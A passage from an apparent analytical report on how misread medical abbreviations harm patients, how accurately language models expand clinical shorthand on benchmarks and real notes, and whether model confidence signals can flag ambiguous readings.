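| B | An error occurred but did not reach the patient | 67.2% |
| C | The error reached the patient and did no harm | 3.8% |
| D | The error reached the patient, who needed monitoring to rule out harm or treatment to prevent it | About 0.7% |
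| E to I | The patient came to harm, from temporary injury (E) to death (I) | 0.3% |

About 81% of the errors began when someone prescribed the drug, so the people who transcribed the order, dispensed the drug and gave it to the patient each had a chance to catch them.

The table gives a rough estimate of *d*, the probability that a downstream check catches an error. Leaving out category A, about 13,070 reports described actual errors, and about 12,200 of those errors (93%) never reached a patient. That is close to the 90% in the pharmacist example, but it is probably too high, because unnoticed errors go unreported and are the most likely to reach patients. Many category B reports may also describe a pharmacist objecting to a banned form that a doctor wrote, when nobody had misread anything. Staff classified 67.5% of the errors as "prescribing" and only 20.7% as wrong dose or quantity.

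About 800 reports in Brunetti's data fell into categories C and D, where the error reached the patient without causing harm. This suggests that he was wrong to say someone must have caught any error that did no harm. *Abbreviations*, a 2005 advisory from Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority, describes a patient who received the antibiotic azithromycin four times a day because someone read "QD" as "QID", and who was unharmed only by luck.

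A check can also introduce an error. In one MEDMARX case, a doctor ordered an epidural of the opioid hydromorphone at 2 µg/mL. The pharmacist prepared it at 2 mg/mL, a thousand times too strong, and the nurse gave it. The patient needed a ventilator and chest compressions.

### Which shorthand did the harm

"QD" accounted for 43.1% of the classified reports, far more than any other form. But it is missing from the researchers' list of the five groups most associated with harm:

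| Group | Reports | Harmful reports | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "U" for units | 2,378 | 30 | 1.3% |
| Abbreviated drug names, such as "HCTZ" | 152 | 3 | 2.0% |
| Shortened drug names, such as "nitro" | 31 | 2 | 6.5% |
| "TID" for three times daily | 78 | 1 | 1.3% |
| "µg" for microgram | 84 | 1 | 1.2% |

These five groups account for 37 of the 54 harmful reports. The other 17 came from the remaining groups, and the researchers did not say how many involved "QD". Even if all 17 did, only 0.2% of the "QD" reports would have been harmful, compared with 1.3% for "U".

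The difference probably comes from the size of the mistake and the drugs involved. Reading "QD" as "QID" gives a patient four doses a day instead of one, which is tolerable for a short time with many drugs. Reading "U" as a zero multiplies the dose by ten, and doctors prescribe insulin and heparin, a blood thinner, in units. In one Pennsylvania report, an older man twice received 50 units of insulin after staff wrote his dose as "5U". If an assistant chose which terms to ask about by how often staff report them, most of its questions would therefore be about a fairly harmless term.

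More than half of the harmful reports involved "U", which an assistant reading typed text won't mistake for a zero. Its usual difficulty is shorthand with more than one meaning, and for that the MEDMARX figures are much thinner:

- "MS" and "MSO4" for morphine sulfate made up 9.7% of the reports. The researchers counted them together, which mixes a term that has several meanings with one that people confuse with "MgSO4".
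- "x 3 d", which can mean three days or three doses, made up 1.2%.
- "d/c", for discharge or discontinue, made up 1.1%.

Abbreviated and shortened drug names bring the total to about 13% of the reports, though some of those are really about look-alike letters. The researchers gave no separate harm figures for "MS", "x 3 d" or "d/c".

Drug names deserve more attention than their report counts alone would justify. "Nitro" can mean nitroglycerin or nitroprusside, two drugs that both lower blood pressure but differ in strength and risks, and the word is ambiguous even when typed. Across the two groups of drug names, five of 183 reports (2.7%) described harm, about twice the rate for "U". Both harmful reports about shortened names described patients who needed treatment to keep them alive. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they support asking about an unclear drug name even when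 a pharmacist will see the order.

### Whether a question would have prevented the harm

In one of the MEDMARX cases, a 62-year-old patient on hemodialysis had a viral infection, and the doctor ordered acyclovir "with HD", meaning hemodialysis. Someone read "HD" as "TID", three times daily. The kidneys clear acyclovir, so a dialysis patient should receive it once a day, after dialysis. This patient received three doses a day for two days, became delirious and died.

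An assistant reading the typed order would probably have had no reason to ask what "HD" meant, because the patient was on dialysis and the correct reading fits. If the order had been scanned, character recognition might have turned "HD" into "TID" before the assistant saw it, and "TID" looks clear. The assistant could still have caught the error by comparing the dose with the patient's kidney function, which would have shown that three doses a day was too many. An assistant that looked only for ambiguous terms, without checking the order as a whole, would not make that comparison.

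Another patient, a 53-year-old man, had chest pain that his cardiologist thought came from the stomach. The cardiologist ordered an "MDX/GI" cocktail, and the pharmacy correctly made it from Mylanta (an antacid), dicyclomine (which relaxes the gut) and Xylocaine. Xylocaine is a brand of lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and the man's records showed he was allergic to it. Neither the doctor nor the nurses knew the cocktail contained it. He struggled to breathe, and staff called an emergency team and gave him epinephrine.

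Nobody misread the order, so asking the doctor what he meant would not have helped. Asking him for the ingredients might not have helped either, because he didn't know they included lidocaine. The best response here was to write out the ingredients of "MDX" beside the allergy list, which could have exposed the problem. An assistant that didn't recognise the term would have needed to ask the pharmacist or look up the hospital's recipe.

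In a Pennsylvania case, a doctor ordered "MgSo4 2g" (magnesium sulfate) for a 45-year-old woman. The clerk and the nurse read it as morphine sulfate, which seemed reasonable because she was in pain, and she received 2 mg of morphine. The dose should have ruled out morphine, but they evidently misread the grams as milligrams too. An assistant would see the "Mg" in typed text, but if the order said only "MS", it could make the same mistake by giving too much weight to her pain and too little to the dose. Software that checked the dose against each possible drug would be a better safeguard than a general impression of which drug fits.

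A Canadian case is closer to an assistant's usual problem. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP Canada Updated Do Not Use Abbreviation List* (2018) describes instructions for gradually stopping a steroid, written as "2/7" and then "1/7". The prescriber meant one dose for two days and the next for one day, using a convention in which the 7 stands for the days of the week. Someone read this as two weeks and then one week, so the patient took the drug for much longer than intended and was hospitalized with side effects.

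"2/7" is still ambiguous when typed. It could mean three days of treatment or three weeks, and doctors prescribe steroid courses of both lengths. An assistant turning the prescription into patient instructions should have asked the prescriber, who could have answered with one word.

### Tracing the other evidence

Some of the more striking claims about shorthand have weak sources. In a 2012 paper on Edmonton's campaign against banned abbreviations, Horon, Hayek and Montgomery report that Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority reviewed 103 critical incidents and found that 56% involved dangerous abbreviations or dose expressions. They attribute the figure to a teleconference that ISMP sponsored on 4 February 2005. The authority's March 2005 advisory mentions more than 200 reports of errors linked to abbreviations, but not the 103 incidents or the 56%.

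The teleconference figure could still be accurate. It differs so much from MEDMARX's 4.7% partly because it covers only critical incidents. But Horon and colleagues don't say how the authority chose the 103 incidents, and an incident can involve an abbreviation without being caused by it, so the figure isn't a sound basis for estimating how often shorthand injures patients.

Drug Topics' *Study concludes abbreviations threaten patient safety* mistakenly reported that Brunetti's study attributed 7,000 deaths a year to abbreviations. The study gave 7,000 as an upper estimate of annual deaths from all medication errors. Its own data on abbreviations contained 54 reports of harm over three years.

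A survey in Malaysia covers harm that medication reports miss. Researchers questioned 77 doctors and 80 nurses at a hospital in Seremban between December 2013 and May 2014. The table shows how many had encountered each problem because someone misinterpreted an abbreviation:

| Problem | Doctors | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in giving treatment | 13 (16.9%) | 12 (15.0%) |
| Delay in a procedure | 10 (13.0%) | 13 (16.3%) |
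| Delay in diagnosis | 12 (15.6%) | 6 (7.5%) |
| Wrong diagnosis | 9 (11.7%) | 4 (5.0%) |
| Wrong treatment | 7 (9.1%) | 4 (5.0%) |
| Wrong procedure | 2 (2.6%) | 4 (5.0%) |

The survey asked staff what they had encountered, so some may have described a colleague's mistake, and several may have described the same one. The results therefore don't show how many physicians made such mistakes, although *Deciphering Abbreviations in Malaysian Clinical Notes Using Machine Learning* later cited them as showing that 9% to 12% of physicians had made wrong diagnoses and given wrong treatments. The survey also relied on memory and did not record how badly patients were affected.

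Even so, the doctors mentioned wrong diagnoses slightly more often than wrong treatments. MEDMARX collected only medication errors, so it would not show how often someone misread "MS" in a patient's history as multiple sclerosis. Assistants that summarise notes and draft letters are more likely to make that kind of mistake than to get a drug order wrong.

The "CA" incident also lacks detail. *PLACID* (Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell, 2026) describes a clinician who didn't know the abbreviation and read "CA", meant as cancer, as cardiac arrest. The patient received unnecessary resuscitation and harmful doses of catecholamines, drugs that stimulate the heart, while chemotherapy was delayed. The story comes from a 2025 paper by Berger and colleagues in the *Journal of Critical Care*.

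The retelling leaves open whether anyone checked for a pulse, as a clinician normally would before treating a cardiac arrest. Aithal and colleagues don't say where or when the incident occurred, or what happened to the patient. *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine* describes Berger's paper as a qualitative study of abbreviations in intensive care and lists ChatGPT-4o as the model it used. The incident illustrates how a misreading could cause harm, but not how often that happens.

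According to a blog post from The BMJ, the journal once printed an abbreviation to save space and defined it clearly in a footnote, but a busy clinician in Britain still nearly prescribed four times the correct dose. A doctor could also overlook an assistant's note about how it interpreted an abbreviation, so including that note may not be enough to prevent a mistake.

None of the injuries in these records came from an AI system expanding shorthand wrongly. The MEDMARX and Pennsylvania reports predate today's assistants, and a clinician, not an AI system, misread "CA". AI systems have produced wrong expansions, such as the scribe's "Brazilian Butt Lift" and the package size that became "three times a day", but those examples are of errors in documents, not injured patients. An injury caused by a wrong AI expansion would also be hard to trace, because whoever investigates it may never see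 the original abbreviation.

### What the counts leave out

Hospitals joined MEDMARX voluntarily, and their staff decided what to report. By contrast, the Patient Safety Authority's *Newsletter May 2026* (2026) says that licensed facilities in Pennsylvania must report every event that harms or could harm a patient, and that the state's system has collected more than 5.8 million reports since 2004. But facilities can't report errors that nobody recognised, even when the law requires reporting.

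The ban on abbreviations probably led staff to look for the banned forms and name them in reports. Before the Joint Commission adopted its safety goals in 2002, abbreviations accounted for about 1% of the medication errors in MEDMARX. From 2003 to 2006, the average was 4.5%. A real increase of that size is unlikely, because hospitals were telling doctors to stop using the abbreviations during those years. The change in reporting would also inflate the share of reports about "QD" compared with ambiguous terms that were not on the list.

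The harm figure may also be too low. Brunetti called 0.3% "a huge underestimate" because the study did not examine whether errors lengthened hospital stays or whether wrong antibiotic doses encouraged resistance. The researchers also thought staff had graded some errors too cautiously, particularly those involving "U" and the two sulfates.

Error reports also leave out the many times that people read an abbreviation correctly. In the Edmonton study, doctors at three hospitals wrote 917 orders containing at least one banned form on one day in January 2005, or 22.2% of all orders. Hospitals in the MEDMARX study reported 54 harmful cases in three years. The two figures come from different countries and can't be combined into a rate, but they suggest that any one use of a banned form very rarely injures anyone, even if hospitals missed most of the harm.

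StatPearls, an online medical reference, goes further and says that the examples of harm are anecdotal and that good clinical evidence of danger is lacking. This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims to know the rate of harm, but the individual cases are no less serious, and StatPearls still advises staff not to act on unclear orders.

Much of the evidence also comes from handwritten orders. Patient Safety Solutions cites a Canadian hospital audit that found dangerous abbreviations in 24.1% of paper orders but only 0.4% of electronic ones. Electronic prescribing has therefore removed much of the problem that MEDMARX recorded. It has done less for clinical notes, where doctors still type freely. Harshe and colleagues quote one progress-note sentence with twelve acronyms and three other abbreviations. For an assistant, the old figures probably overstate the danger of misread letters and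 are little help in judging the danger of terms with several meanings.

### Patients with nobody checking

The harm rate in MEDMARX is low partly because people caught errors before they reached patients. About 870 of the classified reports described errors that reached a patient, and 54 of those errors, or about 6%, did harm. If all 13,070 errors had reached patients and harmed them at the same rate, about 810 would have done harm, 15 times as many.

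That calculation is only a rough guide. The figure of 810 is too high if many of the intercepted "errors" were banned forms that nobody misread, and too low if pharmacists were especially good at stopping the most dangerous mistakes, such as tenfold overdoses. The 0.3% comes from hospitals where several trained people handled each order, so it shouldn't be applied to a patient who asks a chatbot about a letter at home.

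Patients can sometimes catch an error. The Pennsylvania advisory describes a man whose usual insulin dose was 4 units. A nurse recorded it as "4U", and a doctor misread that as 44. The man received one overdose, which did not harm him. Before another dose, the nurse told him it was 44 units, and he replied that he took only 4. He could correct her because he knew his usual dose and she had said the number aloud.

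A patient who doesn't know what an abbreviation means can't tell whether a chatbot has explained it correctly. *Abbreviations*, an article in Public Health Post, reports on a study of five medical abbreviations. Fewer than 20% of the participants understood four of them, including "NPO" (nothing by mouth) and "PRN" (as needed).

Suppose a woman comes home from hospital with a sheet headed "D/C meds" that lists two heart drugs. The heading probably means the drugs she should take after discharge. If a chatbot tells her it means "discontinued", she may stop taking both, and no pharmacist will see the chatbot's answer. In hospital, colleagues or the medication chart could have alerted a nurse who misread the heading.

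The harm depends on what the patient does next. If she only wants to understand an old letter, a wrong answer may confuse or frighten her, but it probably won't change her treatment. If she is about to start, stop or change a drug, the chatbot should explain that "D/C" can mean "discharge" or "discontinue" and ask whether the sheet has a separate list of drugs to stop. If the meaning is still unclear, it should tell her to call the ward or her pharmacist before changing anything.

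## How far accuracy scores predict errors on real notes

A patient at home has nobody to check a chatbot's reading of "D/C", so it matters how often chatbots get such terms wrong. In published tests, good systems choose the right meaning of an ambiguous term about 95% of the time, but a note can contain many such terms. If it has 20, an assistant with 95% accuracy gets one wrong on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the assistant would misread at least one term in about 64% of such notes.

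| Accuracy per ambiguous term | Notes with an error if each has 5 such terms | Notes with an error if each has 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41% | 88% |
| 95% | 23% | 64% |
| 98% | 10% | 33% |
| 99% | 5% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 2% |

Twenty abbreviations is high for a short clinic note. GPT-4 expanded about 16 per note in the neurology clinic, and many of those were terms like "BP" that hardly anyone would misread. Twenty is more plausible for a discharge letter, since the letters audited at Royal Melbourne Hospital had about 59 abbreviations each.

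Errors are probably not independent either. An assistant that misreads "MS" once in a note is likely to misread it again, and a note full of local shorthand may cause several errors. The average would still be one error per note, but fewer notes would contain errors and some would contain many.

### What the tests leave out

Most tests give each abbreviation one correct meaning, so an assistant gets no credit for noticing that a snippet is unclear. Moon's annotators could not tell which joints "MP" meant in 105 of 500 snippets. If test designers drop such snippets, the test becomes easier than real notes. If they keep them and choose a meaning for each, a lucky guess scores higher than a sensible question.

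One sentence in the tests by Aithal and colleagues compares how "ED staff" and "SP" check cardiac devices. MedGemma, a medical model, reasoned that "SP" might be another type of staff or another department, but that there was too little context to be sure. A careful human reader could well agree, but the scoring gave no credit for expressing that uncertainty.

Other snippets are unusually easy. *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) points out that a CASI snippet can give away the answer, for example by mentioning an "enterocutaneous fistula" shortly before an "EC fistula".

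Reverse substitution may also make tests too easy, because the original writer chose to spell the term out. People may do this where an abbreviation would confuse the reader, and they probably spell out the surrounding words too. A hurried note contains fewer clues to an abbreviation's meaning. Google's system did about as well on abbreviations that the original writers had used, so this did not seem to matter much there, but those notes came from the same two Boston collections as the artificial examples.

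Some tests supply a list of possible meanings, which an assistant reading a real note doesn't have. Even a good list may lack the right meaning. *Word sense disambiguation of acronyms in clinical narratives* cites research in which the two largest biomedical lists covered only 75% and 68% of the acronyms in clinical notes. A long list can also offer too many meanings to choose from. *A Medical Information Extraction Workbench to Process German Clinical Text* (2022) reports that a German web dictionary gives 61 expansions for "KS", including cold sweats and caesarean section, and that clinical text doesn't always provide the context to choose between them.

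Averages also hide errors on rare meanings. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (Patterson, South and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "CCS", which can mean cubic centimetres or the Canadian Cardiovascular Society score, a measure of severity. Fewer than 0.1% of mentions refer to the score. A program that always answered "cubic centimetres" would be more than 99.9% accurate but would misread every mention of the score.

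A program that reads the context can have trouble with "CCS" too. Suppose that 1,000 of the million mentions are scores, and that the program correctly labels 99% of the mentions of each meaning. It finds 990 scores but also labels 9,990 volumes as scores. Only 9% of the "scores" it reports are real, so a researcher collecting them would have a nearly useless dataset despite the program's 99% accuracy.

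Models may also have memorised public test sets. CASI has been online since 2012, and Jia and colleagues did not test Claude on it because Claude's training data might have included the answers. They searched two open collections of training text for ten CASI sentences and found none. This is mildly reassuring about models trained on those collections, but not about commercial models whose training data is secret.

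### The same system on different notes

Testing one system on two sets of text is a direct way to see how well its score on one predicts its score on the other. Sung, Hu and Chen (2024), in *Disambiguating Clinical Abbreviations by One-to-All Classification*, trained a small language model on the Minnesota data, where it scored 98.4%. They then tested it on 998 sentences from the neurology department of a Taiwanese hospital. The sentences contained five abbreviations, whose correct meanings were all in the Minnesota data. They also retrained the model with five or ten of the hospital's notes.

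| Abbreviation | Accuracy with no local notes | With 5 local notes | With 10 local notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| DM | 62.1% | 70.3% | 100% |
| CVA | 96.2% | 98.7% | 100% |
| PM | 77.3% | 100% | 100% |
| PA | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The 98.4% score would have predicted accuracy well for "ER" and "CVA" but very poorly for "PA". The jumps to exactly 100% suggest that some abbreviations appeared in only a few sentences, so the figures for individual abbreviations are rough. Still, a few local examples largely solved the problem, which suggests that a hospital could improve an assistant just by giving it some of the hospital's own notes.

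Rare terms cause a similar drop. *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis* (Tang, Verket and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares the words around an abbreviation with sample sentences for each of its meanings. It scored 96.1% on CASI but 64.5% on the 302 snippets that clinicians had written for Google's study. Of the more than 380 different abbreviations in those snippets, the system had few sample sentences for 100 and none for another 59. Google's model scored 97% on the same snippets, but it had trained on most of the abbreviations.

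Results in one language may not hold in another. In *Embedding-Based Acronym Disambiguation Supported by Large Language Models in German Clinical Narratives*, Kugic, Schulz and Kreuzthaler (2025) report that with one prompting method, GPT-4 scored 98% on a subset of CASI but 65% on 500 snippets from Austrian hospital records. The Austrian snippets were 100 characters long and covered only three highly ambiguous acronyms, "AP", "HT" and "VA". The two experts who judged the answers almost always agreed with each other, which suggests that the context usually made the meaning clear to a specialist, even when GPT-4 got it wrong.

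The same paper gives a reason to distrust artificial notes. The researchers asked GPT-4o to write sample snippets for each meaning and built a second system that matched real snippets against them. Without real examples to imitate, GPT-4o wrote mostly in full sentences and made up some words, and the best version of the system scored 47%. With two real snippets for each meaning in the prompt, the best score was 69%.

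All three comparisons changed more than the hospital. The Austrian test also changed the language and the mix of acronyms, and the other two used systems much weaker than a current assistant. The comparisons show that a system can score above 95% on CASI and still make frequent errors elsewhere, but they don't show how far a new model's score would fall.

### Results from newer models

Early chatbots had trouble with real notes. *Clinical Acronym Disambiguation via ChatGPT and BING* (Kugic, Kreuzthaler and Schulz, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 acronyms from German-language discharge summaries. The model's F1 score was 0.679, which combines precision (74% of its answers were right) and recall (it found 63% of all the right answers). In one case, it read "VU" as *Verkehrsunfall* (traffic accident) when the doctor meant *Voruntersuchung* (preliminary assessment).

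This test probably underestimated the model. The snippets were only 70 characters long, and the researchers had removed common words, symbols and anything containing a digit because these disrupt web searches, which they were testing as another method. This would remove the "2 g" that shows an order for "MS" means magnesium sulfate.

*Medical Abbreviation Disambiguation with Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4 did much better than LLaMA models when neither had been trained specifically for the task. The comparison used MeDAL, a dataset that Wen, Lu and Reddy (2020) made by replacing full terms in research abstracts with their abbreviations. Abstracts use different terms from hospital notes. For example, Wen and colleagues list morphinone reductase, magnetoresistance and menstrual regulation as meanings of "MR", whereas a cardiologist is more likely to mean mitral regurgitation.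 They also left out any term with more than one abbreviation, which would exclude morphine sulfate if their source listed both "MS" and "MSO4". The comparison is therefore better evidence that GPT-4 was ahead of LLaMA than of how well either would do on hospital notes.

Jia and colleagues' test, MedLingo, uses 100 pieces of jargon from real discharge notes, each in a short question with little context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96%, Llama 3.3 70B scored 83%, and the original LLaMA 7B scored 54%.

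The errors were related to the text the models were trained on. "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) appears 10,766 times in the hospital's notes, but the researchers estimated that only 12 documents in Dolma, a huge open collection of training text, use it in that sense. Every model except Claude got it wrong. Across the 100 terms, a term's frequency in the notes was almost unrelated to its frequency in Dolma (a correlation of 0.15), so a term that doctors use routinely can be almost absent from training text. Training on notes seemed to help. MeLLaMA 13B, whose training included notes from the same collection, scored 84%, compared with 61% for the model it was based on.

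However, MedLingo mainly tests vocabulary. A model that expands "AVSS" correctly may still give the wrong meaning for "MS". The notes also came from a single hospital.

PLACID, the March 2026 study by Aithal and colleagues, tested models small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, so that patients' notes would stay on site. The best score for finding acronyms was 0.99, but the best general-purpose model scored 0.66 at expanding them. The best expansion score rose to 0.81 when the researchers added medically trained models and told the models which acronym to expand. The easier task and a different set of texts may partly explain the rise, though the medical models also beat the general ones under the same conditions.

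The 0.66 measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, not the percentage of expansions that were right. "Magnesium sulfate" would score 0.5 if the correct answer were "morphine sulfate", because one of the two words matches. "Heart attack" would score zero for "myocardial infarction", although it means the same thing.

The texts were also research abstracts, and few of the acronyms in them were ambiguous. The first set had 748 meanings for 671 acronyms. A program that knew each acronym's most common meaning in the set would have been right 94% of the time without reading the sentences. The small models' low scores therefore probably reflect gaps in medical vocabulary more than difficulty using context.

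No one appears to have published abbreviation tests of the frontier models of late 2026. The nearest evidence is the registry study by Matheson and colleagues, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for its harder questions. Overall accuracy was 89.6%, but it fell to 84.0% when each question counted equally, because the easy questions applied to more patients. Accuracy was only 68% on the seemingly simple yes-or-no question of whether a patient had ever had a heart attack.

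Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) describes an even larger gap on a benchmark called BRIDGE. Top models scored about 92 on medical exams, but the best score on tasks from real clinical text was 44.8%. Neither study tested shorthand separately, so current models could expand it very well and still fail these tasks for other reasons.

### The case for guessing anyway

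People who favour expanding from context can reply that most of these scores come from old or small models, and that newer ones do better. In *Zero- and few-shot Named Entity Recognition and Text Expansion in medication prescriptions* (Isaradech, Riedel and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 expanded shorthand in prescriptions with an F1 score of 0.87 when the prompt included some examples. Most of the newer models tested, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, scored higher.

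Models that fail a clinical test may still have understood its abbreviations. *D-NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024) looked at 31 questions with medical abbreviations. Seven models made between 4 and 10 mistakes each, but all understood the abbreviations and mostly went wrong in reasoning about numbers. The questions came from a contest about clinical trial reports, which are usually tidier than ward notes.

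Hier and colleagues closely compared 20 of GPT-4's rewritten neurology notes with the originals and found no loss of clinical content. This result would have been almost impossible if 64% of the notes had contained an error that the reviewers would recognise. But a sample of 20 is too small to rule out a lower rate. If 14% of notes had such an error, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 20. The reviewers were also looking for missing content, and a wrong expansion can be easy to overlook because nothing appears to be missing.

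Accuracy scores may also be a poor guide to errors on real notes because some tests give a model only 70 or 100 characters of text, while an assistant can often read the whole note. Wider context significantly improved accuracy in *Automatically disambiguating medical acronyms with ontology-aware deep learning*. But a whole chart may be too much. In Matheson and colleagues' pilot study, the model found an average of 89 possible sources for each question about a patient's history, and it could answer from fewer than half of them. They also cite reports that giving a model more of the chart made its diagnoses worse.

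Supporters of guessing can also reasonably argue that many of the remaining errors in PLACID's word-overlap scores, and in some of Google's, are harmless differences in wording. The errors in MedLingo and the GPT-3.5 study were mostly real ones, like the traffic accident, because both tests allowed for such differences. MedLingo counted "basic metabolic profile" as correct for "basic metabolic panel", and an expert in the GPT-3.5 study accepted several versions of each answer.

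### What a better test would contain

A better test would include terms that experts agree they can't resolve, and would count a question or a flag as the right response to them. The test is fair only if the experts see exactly what the assistant sees. Patterson and colleagues warn that if annotators can also consult earlier notes or other data, the test requires something the system cannot do.

The experts would also need a strict definition of "unclear", or they might mark every term that has two dictionary entries. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) gives suitable rules for marking ambiguity in medical conversations. Annotators mark the smallest phrase that causes the ambiguity, unless one interpretation is overwhelmingly more natural. By that standard, they would mark "MS" in the night nurse's instruction but not "MS 2 g".

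Experts sometimes disagree about what an abbreviation means, and Matheson and colleagues suggest using that disagreement in training and evaluation. A model should find the experts' answer when they agree, and spread its confidence over the answers they consider defensible when they don't. For an unclear "MP", the target might be half its confidence on the toes and half on the fingers.

The test should also weight errors by harm. In an invented example, a test has 100 terms, five of which experts can't resolve. One assistant guesses every time. It gets 93 of the 95 clear terms right and happens to match the label on three of the unclear ones. Another gets 92 of the clear terms right and flags all five unclear ones. Ordinary scoring puts the guesser ahead, 96 to 92. But suppose one of the guesser's four errors confuses morphine with magnesium and counts as 100, while every other error counts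 as 1 and each flag counts as 2. The guesser's total loss is then 103, and the other assistant's is 13.

Patterson and colleagues say that published benchmark scores are rarely a reliable guide to a specific clinical task, so a hospital would need to run such a test on its own notes. Rare meanings would take the most work. Staff would have to read at least 100,000 randomly chosen mentions of "CCS" to find 100 that are scores. Patterson and colleagues faced a similar problem with a rare form of skin cancer, and they used a simple program to pick out possible mentions, then checked them by hand. A hospital could do the same by searching for "CCS" near "angina", but that would favour mentions with an obvious clue and make the test too easy again. The hospital should therefore add some randomly chosen mentions, even though very few of them will be scores.

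## Whether models can tell when they are unsure of a reading

An assistant that misreads one ambiguous term in twenty could still be fairly safe if its mistakes were among the readings it was least sure of, because it could ask about those. To ask only when necessary, the assistant therefore needs a confidence signal that separates safe guesses from unsafe ones.

### Where confidence figures come from

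Developers have four common ways to get a confidence figure from a language model:

- Token probabilities come from the model's own calculations. A model writes text in short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each piece it could write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the pieces in "magnesium sulfate" gives a probability for the whole phrase.
- Stated confidence is what the model writes when a prompt asks how sure it is, such as "90%" or "9 out of 10".
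- Agreement among samples comes from putting the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in how it picks words. If eight of ten answers are "mental status", the confidence is 80%.
- Semantic entropy also uses repeated answers, but it groups them by meaning first, so that "morphine" and "morphine sulfate" count as one. It then measures how spread out the groups are. The result is 0 if every answer means the same thing, 1 bit if the answers split evenly between two meanings, and about 1.6 bits if they split evenly among three.

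A model tends to give a long phrase a lower probability than a short one because the long phrase has more tokens. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by giving the model lettered options and comparing the probabilities of the letters. *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney and Wails) cautions that a model's certainty about its next token may be a poor guide when several outcomes are possible and each has its own true probability.

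### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The table shows this calculation for 1,000 readings, using invented numbers.

| Average confidence | Readings | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of all readings |
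|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 700 | 665 | 95% | 4 points | 2.8 |
| 80% | 200 | 140 | 70% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| 60% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 10 points | 1.0 |

The expected calibration error is the sum of the last column, 5.8 percentage points. An average this low can hide much larger errors on ambiguous terms. Suppose 600 of the 700 readings in the top row are of clear terms like "BP", and the model gets 597 right. The other 100 are of ambiguous terms, and it gets only 68 right. For the ambiguous terms, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 31 points. An assistant that went ahead whenever it was at least 98% sure, as in the pharmacist example, would act on all 100 of these readings, 32 of which would be wrong.

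Calibration alone is also not enough. The program that answered "stroke, 56% confident" to every "CVA" was well calibrated, but its confidence never changed, so it couldn't show which answers to check. Researchers therefore also measure how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On this measure, called AUROC, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers also use AUROC to score how well a method tells ambiguous questions from clear ones.

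*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies in which suitably prompted models were fairly well calibrated on factual questions and reasoning problems. Such questions normally have one right answer, unlike the question of what a note such as "MS unchanged, recheck in 4 h" means.

### Why confidence fails when several answers are valid

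A model can fail on ambiguous shorthand in two ways. It may be confident in one reading only because it never learned the other, as with "FSH", or it may be uncertain between two answers without indicating why.

"MP" is an example of the second problem. Suppose a note mentions pain in the "MP joint" without saying whether it is in the hand or the foot. An assistant that answers ten times might say "fingers" five times and "toes" five times, which fairly reflects the note's ambiguity. If the note instead says "metacarpophalangeal joint", the joint can only be in the hand, but a model that confuses that word with "metatarsophalangeal" might give the same even split. Sampling therefore can't distinguish the first case, where the doctor's answer would settle the meaning, from the second, where a medical dictionary would be enough and asking would waste the doctor's time.

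Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that this problem is general. They write *p*\* for the true probabilities of the possible answers and *p* for the model's, and split the model's total uncertainty into two parts:

CE(*p*\*, *p*) = H(*p*\*) + KL(*p*\* ‖ *p*)

The left side is the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities. H(*p*\*) is the entropy of the true answers, the ambiguity that training cannot remove. KL(*p*\* ‖ *p*) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, so it is the model's error.

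If a question has one right answer, H(*p*\*) is zero. A model that spreads its probability over several answers can't have put much on the right one, so a wide spread always means a large error. A narrow spread usually means a small error if the model is good on average, so its confidence is then a useful signal.

Neither link holds when more than one answer is valid. Suppose a sentence gives no clue to the meaning of "FSH". In Moon's notes, setting aside a few rarer meanings, it meant the hormone about 53% of the time and the hospital 47%. A model that gave exactly those probabilities would have an entropy of about 1 bit and no error. A model that gave the hormone 99% would have an entropy of only 0.08 bits but an error of about 2.1 bits, so judging the two models by their confidence would favor the less accurate one.

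Tomov and colleagues also show that no formula based only on the model's own probabilities can fix this, because the same probabilities could match the truth exactly or be far from it. Comparing several models doesn't fix it either. If three models each give a different answer with full confidence, their disagreement is as large as it can be, yet their combined probabilities would be exactly right if the three answers were equally valid.

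To test this, the researchers needed questions with several right answers and a true probability for each. They took two existing sets of ambiguous questions and estimated the probabilities by counting how often English Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the question's key words. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", they counted 31 mentions for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 35%, 36% and 29%. The resulting sets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, have 468 and 2,553 questions.

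The table shows how well each signal ranked questions by the size of the model's error, where 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. The last row shows results from combining three models at a time.

| Signal | One right answer (TriviaQA) | Several right answers (MAQA\*) | Several right answers (AmbigQA\*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
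| Probability of the answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Small network trained on the model's internal activity | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
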